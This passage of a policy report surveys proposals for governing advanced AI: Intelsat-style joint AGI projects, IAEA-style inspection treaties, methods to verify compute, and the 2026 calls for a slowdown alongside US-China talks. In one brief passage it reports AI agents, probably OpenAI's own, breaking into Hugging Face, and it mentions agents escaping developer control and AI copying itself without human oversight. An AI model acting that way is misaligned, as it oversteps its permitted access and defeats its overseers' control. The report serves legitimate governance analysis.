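Ian Hogarth had sketched a similar idea, the "Island", in the Financial Times in April 2023. The blog post *Why Creating an ‘Island’ for God-Like AI Might Not Be the Best* (2023) describes it as a metaphorical island where developers would experiment with AGI under controlled and supervised conditions. The site would be highly secure and cut off from the internet. Other attempts to build AGI would be illegal, and companies could sell the Island's results only after proving them safe. MAGIC adds a size limit, a treaty and a plan for sharing benefits.

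An article in TIME presented MAGIC as a possible "CERN for AI". However, scientists at MAGIC could go to prison for revealing their results, whereas CERN has to make its results public.

### How Intelsat shared control

Neither Brundage nor Hausenloy and colleagues work out how the United States would share power with its partners. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers an example. Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, favours the Intelsat model, so its account of the history is probably sympathetic.

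In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite network, which would have mainly served rich countries. The Kennedy administration wanted a system that also reached developing countries, partly to keep them from becoming communist. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, to build a global network with other countries.

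The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964 to found Intelsat, which would own the network. Members invested in it and paid for the service, and in return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology. Their votes depended on how much they expected to use the network, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Comsat represented the United States and also managed the system.

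The United States began with about 61% of the votes. New members could receive at most 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could never fall below half. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but that would have allowed it to fall just below half, which contradicts the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% in the same account.)

The United States could block any decision, but for 14 kinds of important decision it also needed the support of partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members could not settle a dispute over matters such as the budget or launches within 60 days, the threshold fell to 8.5%, and the United States and those three countries could decide without Europe. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

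Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network but lacked the technology. They accepted American control partly because the agreements were temporary and they expected to be in a stronger position later. American negotiators also expected Europe's position to improve, and tried to make the temporary agreements last as long as possible.

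The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979, and set out how members could create separate regional networks. The Soviet Union launched a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small, partly because most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic. Regional satellites and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

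### What the precedent shows

Intelsat shows that a country with a large technological lead may accept partners if it can keep control at first and gets something it could not get alone. The United States wanted a propaganda victory that it could not have won by imposing a network on other countries. It also needed them to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations. When the members later renegotiated, it accepted a much smaller share of the votes.

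It is less clear that an AI leader would do the same. By 1973 the United States already had the kind of satellites it wanted, and losing a vote about telephone capacity would not have threatened its security. A country that had just built superintelligence might no longer need its partners, so its promise to share power later would be harder to believe. Forethought recognises that the United States might refuse such a bargain if it expected its dominance to grow.

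Intelsat also did not have to prevent anyone from building satellites. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, mainly because competing was difficult. Armed forces ran their own classified systems, and the rival Intersputnik did Intelsat little harm. A hidden AI project, however, could threaten every member of a joint project. The precedent is therefore much better evidence about how allies can share votes than about whether they could keep a monopoly over AI.

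### An "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the draft a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this more likely, despite Taiwan's importance to chipmaking.

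The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules on training, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Shares would carry votes, but companies and individuals could not use theirs. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions, such as what goals to give an AI or whether to release it, would need a two-thirds majority.

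MacAskill's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty leaves this out. Without this requirement, the United States could also make major decisions alone if companies bought the entire 23% and only the other shares counted in a vote, because it would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds.

Half of the project's data centres would be on American soil. To stop the United States from seizing the project, every founder would have a switch that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the founders would also encrypt each model and divide it among themselves, so that six of them would have to agree to unlock it. But a model has to be unlocked somewhere to run, and the country hosting it might then be able to copy it. Preventing that would require the kind of secure chips that Brundage wants to develop first.

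The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would probably bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would accept in return for a lead large enough to let the developers pause for a few months when it mattered most. If they didn't pause, the world would have faster AI development and no gain in safety.

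### Which kinds of AI to restrict

MacAskill now thinks that most proposals for joint projects, including his own, restrict too much. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he argues that the ability to do AI research is the most worrying one, because AI that could fully automate that research might start an intelligence explosion.

He would therefore give the project a monopoly only on training runs that are both very large and aimed at AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or create something like an engineered pathogen. Companies could still train other large models, either with permission or under a law banning those abilities. Inspectors could test models during training or work inside the companies. Few companies could afford such large runs, so close supervision would be practical.

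Governments would also pay for AI to help people cope with rapid change, for instance by forecasting events, analysing policies or finding treaties that benefit both sides. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise to buy systems that met a certain standard. Rivals would have less reason to race if they could use this AI too, and the United States might even gain if China had a system good at finding fair agreements.

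The line between permitted and forbidden AI may be hard to draw. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and businesses also pay to use those agents to write ordinary software. A strict rule would ban some of the AI companies' most valuable products, while a loose one might allow the abilities that worry MacAskill. He replies that fraud is illegal even though the law cannot define every case in advance. But a court can punish fraud after it happens, and by the time a court acted against a dangerous model, the model might already have spread. MacAskill also admits that outsiders might be able to retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things.

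### One project or several

Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of an AI system. The chance that at least one loses control is about 23%, so a single project could be safer even if its own risk were 10%. This assumes that one failure would be a catastrophe. If the other laboratories could use their own AI to contain a failure, several projects might be safer than one, because nobody else would have comparable AI to respond if a single project lost control.

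A single project would also be a more valuable target for thieves, who could steal every member's best methods at once. Dividing the secrets among separate teams would limit the damage from one theft, but Brundage worries that dividing them too finely would keep outsiders from trusting the project.

A joint project could also concentrate power. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in "AGI and World Government", summarised in Forethought's *Article Series*, that after a large enough intelligence explosion the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. They therefore prefer a coalition of democracies with explicitly temporary rules, and want it to reassure other countries about their sovereignty. MacAskill's draft treaty would replace its temporary rules within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner, so an explosion that takes months could be over well before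 the rules are replaced.

MacAskill thinks a coalition is less likely than one country to become a dictatorship, because each member would demand protection from the others. Brundage would keep the technology in one project but spread control over it widely. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves, and randomly chosen people might make some decisions. Brundage also warns that a country with a secret AI project could vote to slow down the joint one. All these protections depend on the members being able to overrule whoever runs the data centres. Spreading the data centres across several countries would not guarantee this, just as scattering atomic plants would not have guaranteed it under the Baruch Plan.

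A voluntary project would be easier to start than an exclusive one but could not stop its rivals. An exclusive project could in principle stop them, but its members would have to be able to find hidden projects and be willing to act against them. Under MacAskill's proposal, countries that stayed below 10²⁷ operations per training run, or got permission to exceed that limit, would receive a share of the profits and access to the project's AI. Countries that broke the rule would lose all AI-related trade. This might work on a country that needed imported AI, but China has its own developers and chip industry.

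Supporters also disagree about when to deal with China. Belfield would begin with a pilot among American allies, then expand it, bring in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. By then, China would face a single Western project with most of the world's AI computing power, and might well see it as a bid for dominance. Including China earlier could reduce that fear, but it would make the United States less willing to share its technology.

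### What the companies and the United States would give up

| | 5-4-5 plan | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI outside the project | Legal at first, but probably behind | Illegal | Needs the project's permission |
| What companies give up | Some secrets, chips and independence | All frontier development | Independent frontier training |
| What companies receive | Revenue, prestige and perhaps lighter regulation | No specific offer | Contracts and the right to buy shares |
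| American control | American leadership, with voting rules left open | No special share of votes | 52% of ownership |

Brundage hopes that companies would join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation. Chipmakers and builders could earn money from the new data centres, and some executives might think joining was the right thing to do. Competitors would probably need an antitrust exemption. If companies refused to join, the American government might be able to force them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts, could help create a single project under government control. But this would not bring in foreign companies, and other governments might see the result as an American military project.

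Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would give up sole control over major decisions and let its partners shut down data centres on its territory. In return, it would get money, foreign researchers and priority access to advanced chips. Its allies have more bargaining power than they did in 1964. The United States could build satellites without them then, but it now depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and chips made in Taiwan. Allies could threaten to withhold these supplies or ban their citizens from working on American AI.

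MacAskill concedes that such threats look unlikely today. He thinks they would become plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close, because countries outside an American project would then fear losing all their power. Governments that doubt superintelligence is coming have little reason to join a shared project. But believing it is close would also make sole control more valuable to the United States, which might then be unwilling to share the technology.

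The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a model that would require less from governments. Companies would keep developing AGI under rules set by a government, but people and states around the world could buy shares in them, and those shares would be better protected from being taken away. This could give other countries a stake without anyone having to design a new institution, which would be useful if AGI arrived soon. It would not by itself stop the companies from racing each other.

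## Limits with inspection: an "IAEA for AI" and treaties to halt superintelligence

Proposals to limit AI development and enforce the limits through inspection would need inspectors, as an exclusive joint project would, but not a shared laboratory. They are usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, about a decade after the Baruch Plan failed.

### The nuclear bargain

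The IAEA works much like an auditor. A state tells the agency how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check the accounts, measure samples, and leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium, before a state could turn it into a weapon. For material in its most usable form, they aim to detect the loss within about a month. The agency also helps countries use nuclear power and medicine, which gives them a reason to join.

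The IAEA cannot force a state to comply. Inspectors who are denied access can only report it. The agency's board can then refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

Most of the inspections take place under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they can obtain nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five states that tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

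The NPT mainly restrains countries that have no bomb, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the two leading countries. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side sent its own inspectors to the other's bases to check that the missiles were gone.

### What inspectors caught and missed

Iraq belonged to the NPT and passed its inspections for years. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the uranium that Iraq had declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search the whole country. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never entered. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with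 enrichment equipment.

The IAEA had been checking declared sites while Iraq worked in undeclared ones. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to report much more, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice and test dust for traces of enriched uranium. Most states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

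Better inspection methods do not help much against a state willing to defy other governments. In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two waste sites, announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, and suspended its withdrawal to negotiate with the United States. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors had found the discrepancy 14 years before the test, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked.

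Several states have given up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, and inspectors later checked its records. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia. Libya abandoned its programme in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Inspectors helped to confirm that these states had kept their word, but political changes led them to disarm. Some may regret it, since NATO helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader in 2011, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. A government asked to give up a lead in AI might think of Libya and Ukraine.

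The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without inspectors. It took effect in 1975 and bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but nobody checks that they comply. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. As Belfield points out, American drug companies lobbied against adding inspections in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. AI companies would have the same worry.

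### Four ways to set a limit

Two public appeals have called for limits on AI without specifying who would check compliance. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, such as a ban on AI copying itself without human control. The call left out an IAEA for AI, mostly to attract more signatures. Soon afterwards, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it.

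Four proposals are more specific. Belfield would combine an international AI agency with an agreement on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. William MacAskill, who also drafted the "Intelsat for AGI", proposes a short pause and a global convention in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026). The table gives numerical thresholds in operations per training run.

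| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Extra checks above 10²⁶ | Ban above 10²⁴, approval needed above 10²² | A pause on all new training, then a negotiated pace | Experts declare that an intelligence explosion is starting |
| Inspector | An international AI agency | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | Devices that each side installs in the other's data centres | None named |
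| Penalty | No more advanced chips | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | The other side can reach the violator's newest data centres | No seat at the convention |
| Non-members | Cannot import advanced chips | Cannot get AI chips or the machines to make them, and may face disruption | Expected to follow the two leaders | No seat at the convention |

Belfield's penalty relies on chips going out of date quickly, so that a country cut off from new ones would fall behind. Enforcement would also depend on few companies, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each item that nuclear exporters control. Like the IAEA, the agency would share benefits, for instance by helping members build skills and computing capacity. It would try to make frontier AI safer, not stop it. Belfield expects the agency to start with shared tests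 and remote checks and to enter data centres last, noting that the IAEA took 13 years to agree its model rules for inspections.

This threat works better on countries that have to import their chips, like Saudi Arabia, than on China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, so his plan would do little about the main rivalry, at least at first.

Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development well before it becomes dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict what a model can do before it is trained. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had outlined a similar moratorium. MIRI's limit would ban another training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, though people could go on using existing models. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would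 both have to approve in writing at the site, after checking that the code used only permitted methods.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. But it could pass 10²² operations in about two weeks, so some unapproved training would probably go unnoticed.

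The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of control. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead and might expose secrets, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign it. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building and adding the limits later. The two countries would run the treaty through a council that has to be unanimous, including when it approves challenge inspections to investigate suspected cheating. Read literally, the draft would let either country block a search of its own sites, although its rival could still use satellites and spies.

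Plan A's designers think people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready but cannot prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In their scenario, it would arrive in 2030 without a slowdown. Under the plan, as the blogger hardlyworking1 describes it in *Executive summary*, each country declares its computing power, the whole world pauses new training, and training resumes after long negotiations. The AI Futures Project rejected a permanent halt because it expected one to collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps at a worse political moment. A longer halt would also give secret projects more time to succeed.

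Critics of Plan A focus on politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how to make computing power visible but contains no procedure for making decisions, so it is unclear what would happen if China wanted to resume training and the United States did not. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that a president could deliver even the American half of the deal, because companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and the Senate has to approve treaties.

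MacAskill asks for much less. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month once a panel of experts, guided by technical tests, decided that an intelligence explosion was starting. During that month, governments would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and other urgent problems. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates, though the United States would probably have the final say. The pause would use up only about a sixth of a half-year lead, and politicians might find the danger easier to believe by then. But MacAskill concedes that the convention could be too slow for a very fast explosion, and that rivals would have an extra month to steal American models.

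### How to check computing power

Inspectors would focus on chips because computing power is measurable and a few companies have most of it, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). They would have to count the chips, locate them and check what they are used for.

New chips are the easiest to count. Belfield would give each advanced chip a unique number and record its owners in a register, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would visit data centres at random to check that the chips were there. But many chips are already in use, and some have been smuggled. Scher and colleagues would search for these using supply-chain records, compulsory reports, intelligence and whistleblowers. They think voluntary declarations would fail because each country would assume the other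 was hiding chips.

Satellite images and electricity use can reveal the largest data centres, but a developer could spread training over many smaller ones, so tracking the chips may be better. A trusted computer could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away. That could prove that a chip sold to Germany was not in China, but it would not identify the building. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also fake the reply.

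The hardest task is to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one for customers. Inspectors could begin by limiting the connections between racks (cabinets of chips), because racks exchange huge updates to the model during training but send out much less data when answering customers' questions. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes per second, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would take about 28 hours at one byte per parameter. Developers might get around this by compressing the updates and sending them less often. A rough calculation based on a much smaller model suggests that the limit would then slow training only about tenfold.

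Inspectors could also require operators to wipe each rack's memory regularly, which would destroy any unfinished training run. In an early test, wiping one rack took about a day and still left more than 100 terabytes of data.

Another method is to repeat a random sample of the work. Devices on the cables record what goes into and out of each rack, and a separate machine reruns some of the jobs to see whether an approved model gives the same answers. If the machine reruns one job in 1,000, someone who runs 1,000 forbidden jobs has a 37% chance of escaping detection. With 5,000 forbidden jobs, the chance falls below 1%. The difficulty is who supplies the machine. Inspectors would learn less from a machine that the developer trusts, but one that they trust themselves might leak the developer's methods or customers' messages.

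MIRI's working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines several of these methods to record which chips did each piece of work, and when. A contributor to an online discussion of the paper recommends starting with checks on how companies run models and auditing new models afterwards, because methods for verifying training are not ready.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually satisfy inspectors while protecting secrets, because they let a developer prove mathematically that a computation followed the agreed rules without revealing the model. But they take an enormous amount of extra computing. According to *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training*, which proposes a method for full training runs, earlier systems handled models of up to about 13 billion parameters and could verify only the running or light retraining of a model.

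| Task | Possible in 2026 | Not yet reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Sales records, serial numbers and audits | Counts of smuggled or hidden chips |
| Find data centres | Satellite images, electricity records and timed replies | Finding many small sites that work together |
| Check what they do | Inspectors on site and limits on connections | Fast memory wipes, reruns that protect secrets, and proofs for frontier training |

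In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers some approaches workable but expects severe political obstacles to checking AI inside weapons and other mobile devices. The methods in the middle column also face political obstacles, because most would require the United States and China to let a rival see inside their most valuable data centres.

### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

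Even perfect inspections would not be enough if developers could train increasingly capable models within the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a language model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, it would affect MIRI's limits as follows.

| Years after the treaty | What a run at the fixed limit achieves, compared with the start | Limit needed to stand still | Unmonitored H100s allowed if that limit falls equally fast |
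|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3× | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9× | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 27× | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |

After two years, a fixed limit would permit nine times as much effective training. After a little over four years, a legal training run would match a run a hundred times larger done when the limit began, which is the size Belfield uses to define frontier AI. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the training requirement about sevenfold. Some newer models also do better by spending longer on each answer, which a limit on training does not restrict.

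The limit could be lowered repeatedly. In an emergency, the head of MIRI's technical body could change it immediately for 30 days, but keeping the change longer would require the council's agreement. Within three years, though, even one H100 would be too powerful to leave unmonitored, and eventually home computers would be too. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Plan A's designers also worry about home computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, they suggest that if production of consumer chips seemed likely to double, governments might have to ration the chips through tradable permits or require a design that cannot train AI.

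Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well. They say this is normally a bad idea but see no other way to make a long halt work. Inspectors would interview the people with the necessary skills, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and check approved training runs for forbidden methods. This would severely restrict science, and an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. The restriction could still be useful even if some violations went undetected. If it slowed the yearly gain from better algorithms to 1.5-fold instead of threefold, two years of progress would multiply effective training by 2.25 instead of nine.

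A cap on computing power might slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. Researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work, and some improvements help only very large models. The threefold estimate comes from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so it may be too high under a cap. Nobody has tried such a cap, so the size of the effect is a guess.

Under Plan A, an international consortium would steer developers towards improving AI mainly with more computing power, because inspectors can track chips more easily than ideas. Research would be public, so no company could hide a breakthrough, but people working on a secret project could read it too. MIRI's draft would keep dangerous methods from spreading, but inspectors would find it harder to learn what researchers knew.

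Algorithmic progress matters more the longer a limit has to last. During MacAskill's one-month pause, progress at the threefold rate would add less than 10% to what developers could do with the same chips. Over the 14 years to 2040, that rate would multiply it by almost five million, and the slower 1.5-fold rate would multiply it by about 290.

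## Agreeing on pace: the 2026 calls for a slowdown and the US-China dialogue

Rivals could also slow down without banning anything or sharing a laboratory. In 2026 many of the people who build frontier AI asked governments to prepare for such a slowdown, and the United States and China began official talks about AI. The talks have touched on safety tests, accidents and military use, but neither government has agreed to slow down.

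### The employees' letter

According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. The number of signatures later passed 1,300. The software developer Simon Willison lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

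They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems do the work of AI researchers, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. The letter is a request for a way to slow down later, in case society needs "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

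The American government can already delay a product. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. But a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, and the letter calls for a way to slow that research.

Fortune calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The letter doesn't specify a speed, who would measure it, or what China should do. This probably made it easier to sign, since people who disagree about how to slow down can still agree that someone should work out how. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the letter as proof that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of the result. The letter is good evidence of what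 they fear, but it doesn't show that the tools they want can be built.

### Amodei's three steps

Two weeks before the letter, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI soon found that the agents were probably its own. In August the company announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The incident made it harder to treat loss of control as a distant worry, and by September the heads of several companies were openly calling for a slower pace.

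Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, calls for three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, then the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and finally countries would cooperate. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match it, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

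A company can admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which helps explain why promises to take this step came so quickly. It would not slow development by itself, because someone would still need the power to stop work on a model that evaluators found dangerous. Coordination between companies is harder, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Such coordination would also leave out China unless the third step succeeded.

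Amodei's rough limit is that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. This would work as a rule only if governments agreed on the size of that lead, and estimates for 2026 differ by several months.

### What a slower pace could mean

Someone would also have to decide what to measure. Each obvious choice would slow a different activity and leave a way around the limit.

| Measure of pace | Who could check it | How a developer could keep going |
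|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Inspectors who count chips | Find better algorithms |
| Time between public releases | Anyone | Use new models privately |
| Scores on tests of ability | Outside evaluators | Improve skills that the tests miss |
| Share of research that AI does | People inside the company | Describe the work as led by humans |

The share of research that AI does comes closest to what worries the letter's signatories, but it is also the hardest for a rival government to check, because a foreign inspector would have to see how a company's researchers spend their time.

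### The case against slowing down

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Before his September summit with President Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. He also told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. Trump's two accounts of China's position are hard to reconcile, so they are weak evidence of what Xi wants.

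Still, the worry about losing the lead is reasonable. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones did not, the lead would be gone in six months. If American developers instead slowed to half speed, the lead would last a year. Both figures may be too pessimistic, because Chinese companies learn partly by distilling American models and would have less to copy if those models stopped improving.

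If both countries slowed to half speed, China would need a year instead of six months to reach the current American level, and the gap in ability would stay the same. A slowdown that both sides kept to would therefore hurt the United States much less than one it undertook alone. But China could use the extra time to build up its chip industry. A US government worried about this would want any agreement to cover chips or to let it keep its export controls, which China would probably ask it to drop.

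Mark Zuckerberg of Meta raised a different objection in September. He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. OpenAI's pause in August supports his view, since the company stopped without an agreement, but the pause lasted two weeks and followed a serious accident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among developers that any laboratory would lose too much by slowing down alone.

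Both sides have commercial interests. A slowdown could protect leading companies from those behind them, and Meta's models trail Anthropic's. This is a reason to ask who would set the pace, among governments as well as companies.

### What the two governments announced in September

The White House published the American account of the agreement on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's few sentences on AI. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence), with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a "communication channel for SI incidents".

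| | The White House | The Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the wording the United States uses |
| Incident channel | Agreed | State media confirmed it |

The Chinese name for the talks comes from a government statement that The Express Tribune reported on. The difference between the names could matter in practice. Most researchers think superintelligence does not exist yet, so the two countries would have nothing to report through a channel only for superintelligence incidents, a problem the Chinese name avoids.

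Neither government's public statements explain how the channel would work:

- Which incidents count? They might include an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, the theft of a model, or a dangerous test result that harmed nobody.
- Which office sends a warning, and which one receives it?
- How much does the warning reveal about the model and what it did?
- What should the other country do next?

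Almost eight weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public answer to who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added a few details in a speech that the Treasury released on 10 November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Each country would promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Bessent also expected them to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

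Progress had been slow. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent had said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Six months later, he was still saying he expected an exchange of best practices.

### What happened in Shenzhen

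Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not defined them. Press accounts describe no separate session of officials or technical experts, so the leaders' conversation may have been the exchange that the White House had promised by November.

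Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account. He said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This would go further than what Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese government's summary promised more cooperation on AI, and the American one had not yet appeared when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* was published.

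On the same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that could control or hold back the technology, and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies also took effect that day, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two governments were discussing safety while fighting over chips, and the Shenzhen meeting produced no published rules for the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

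### The Moscow-Washington hotline

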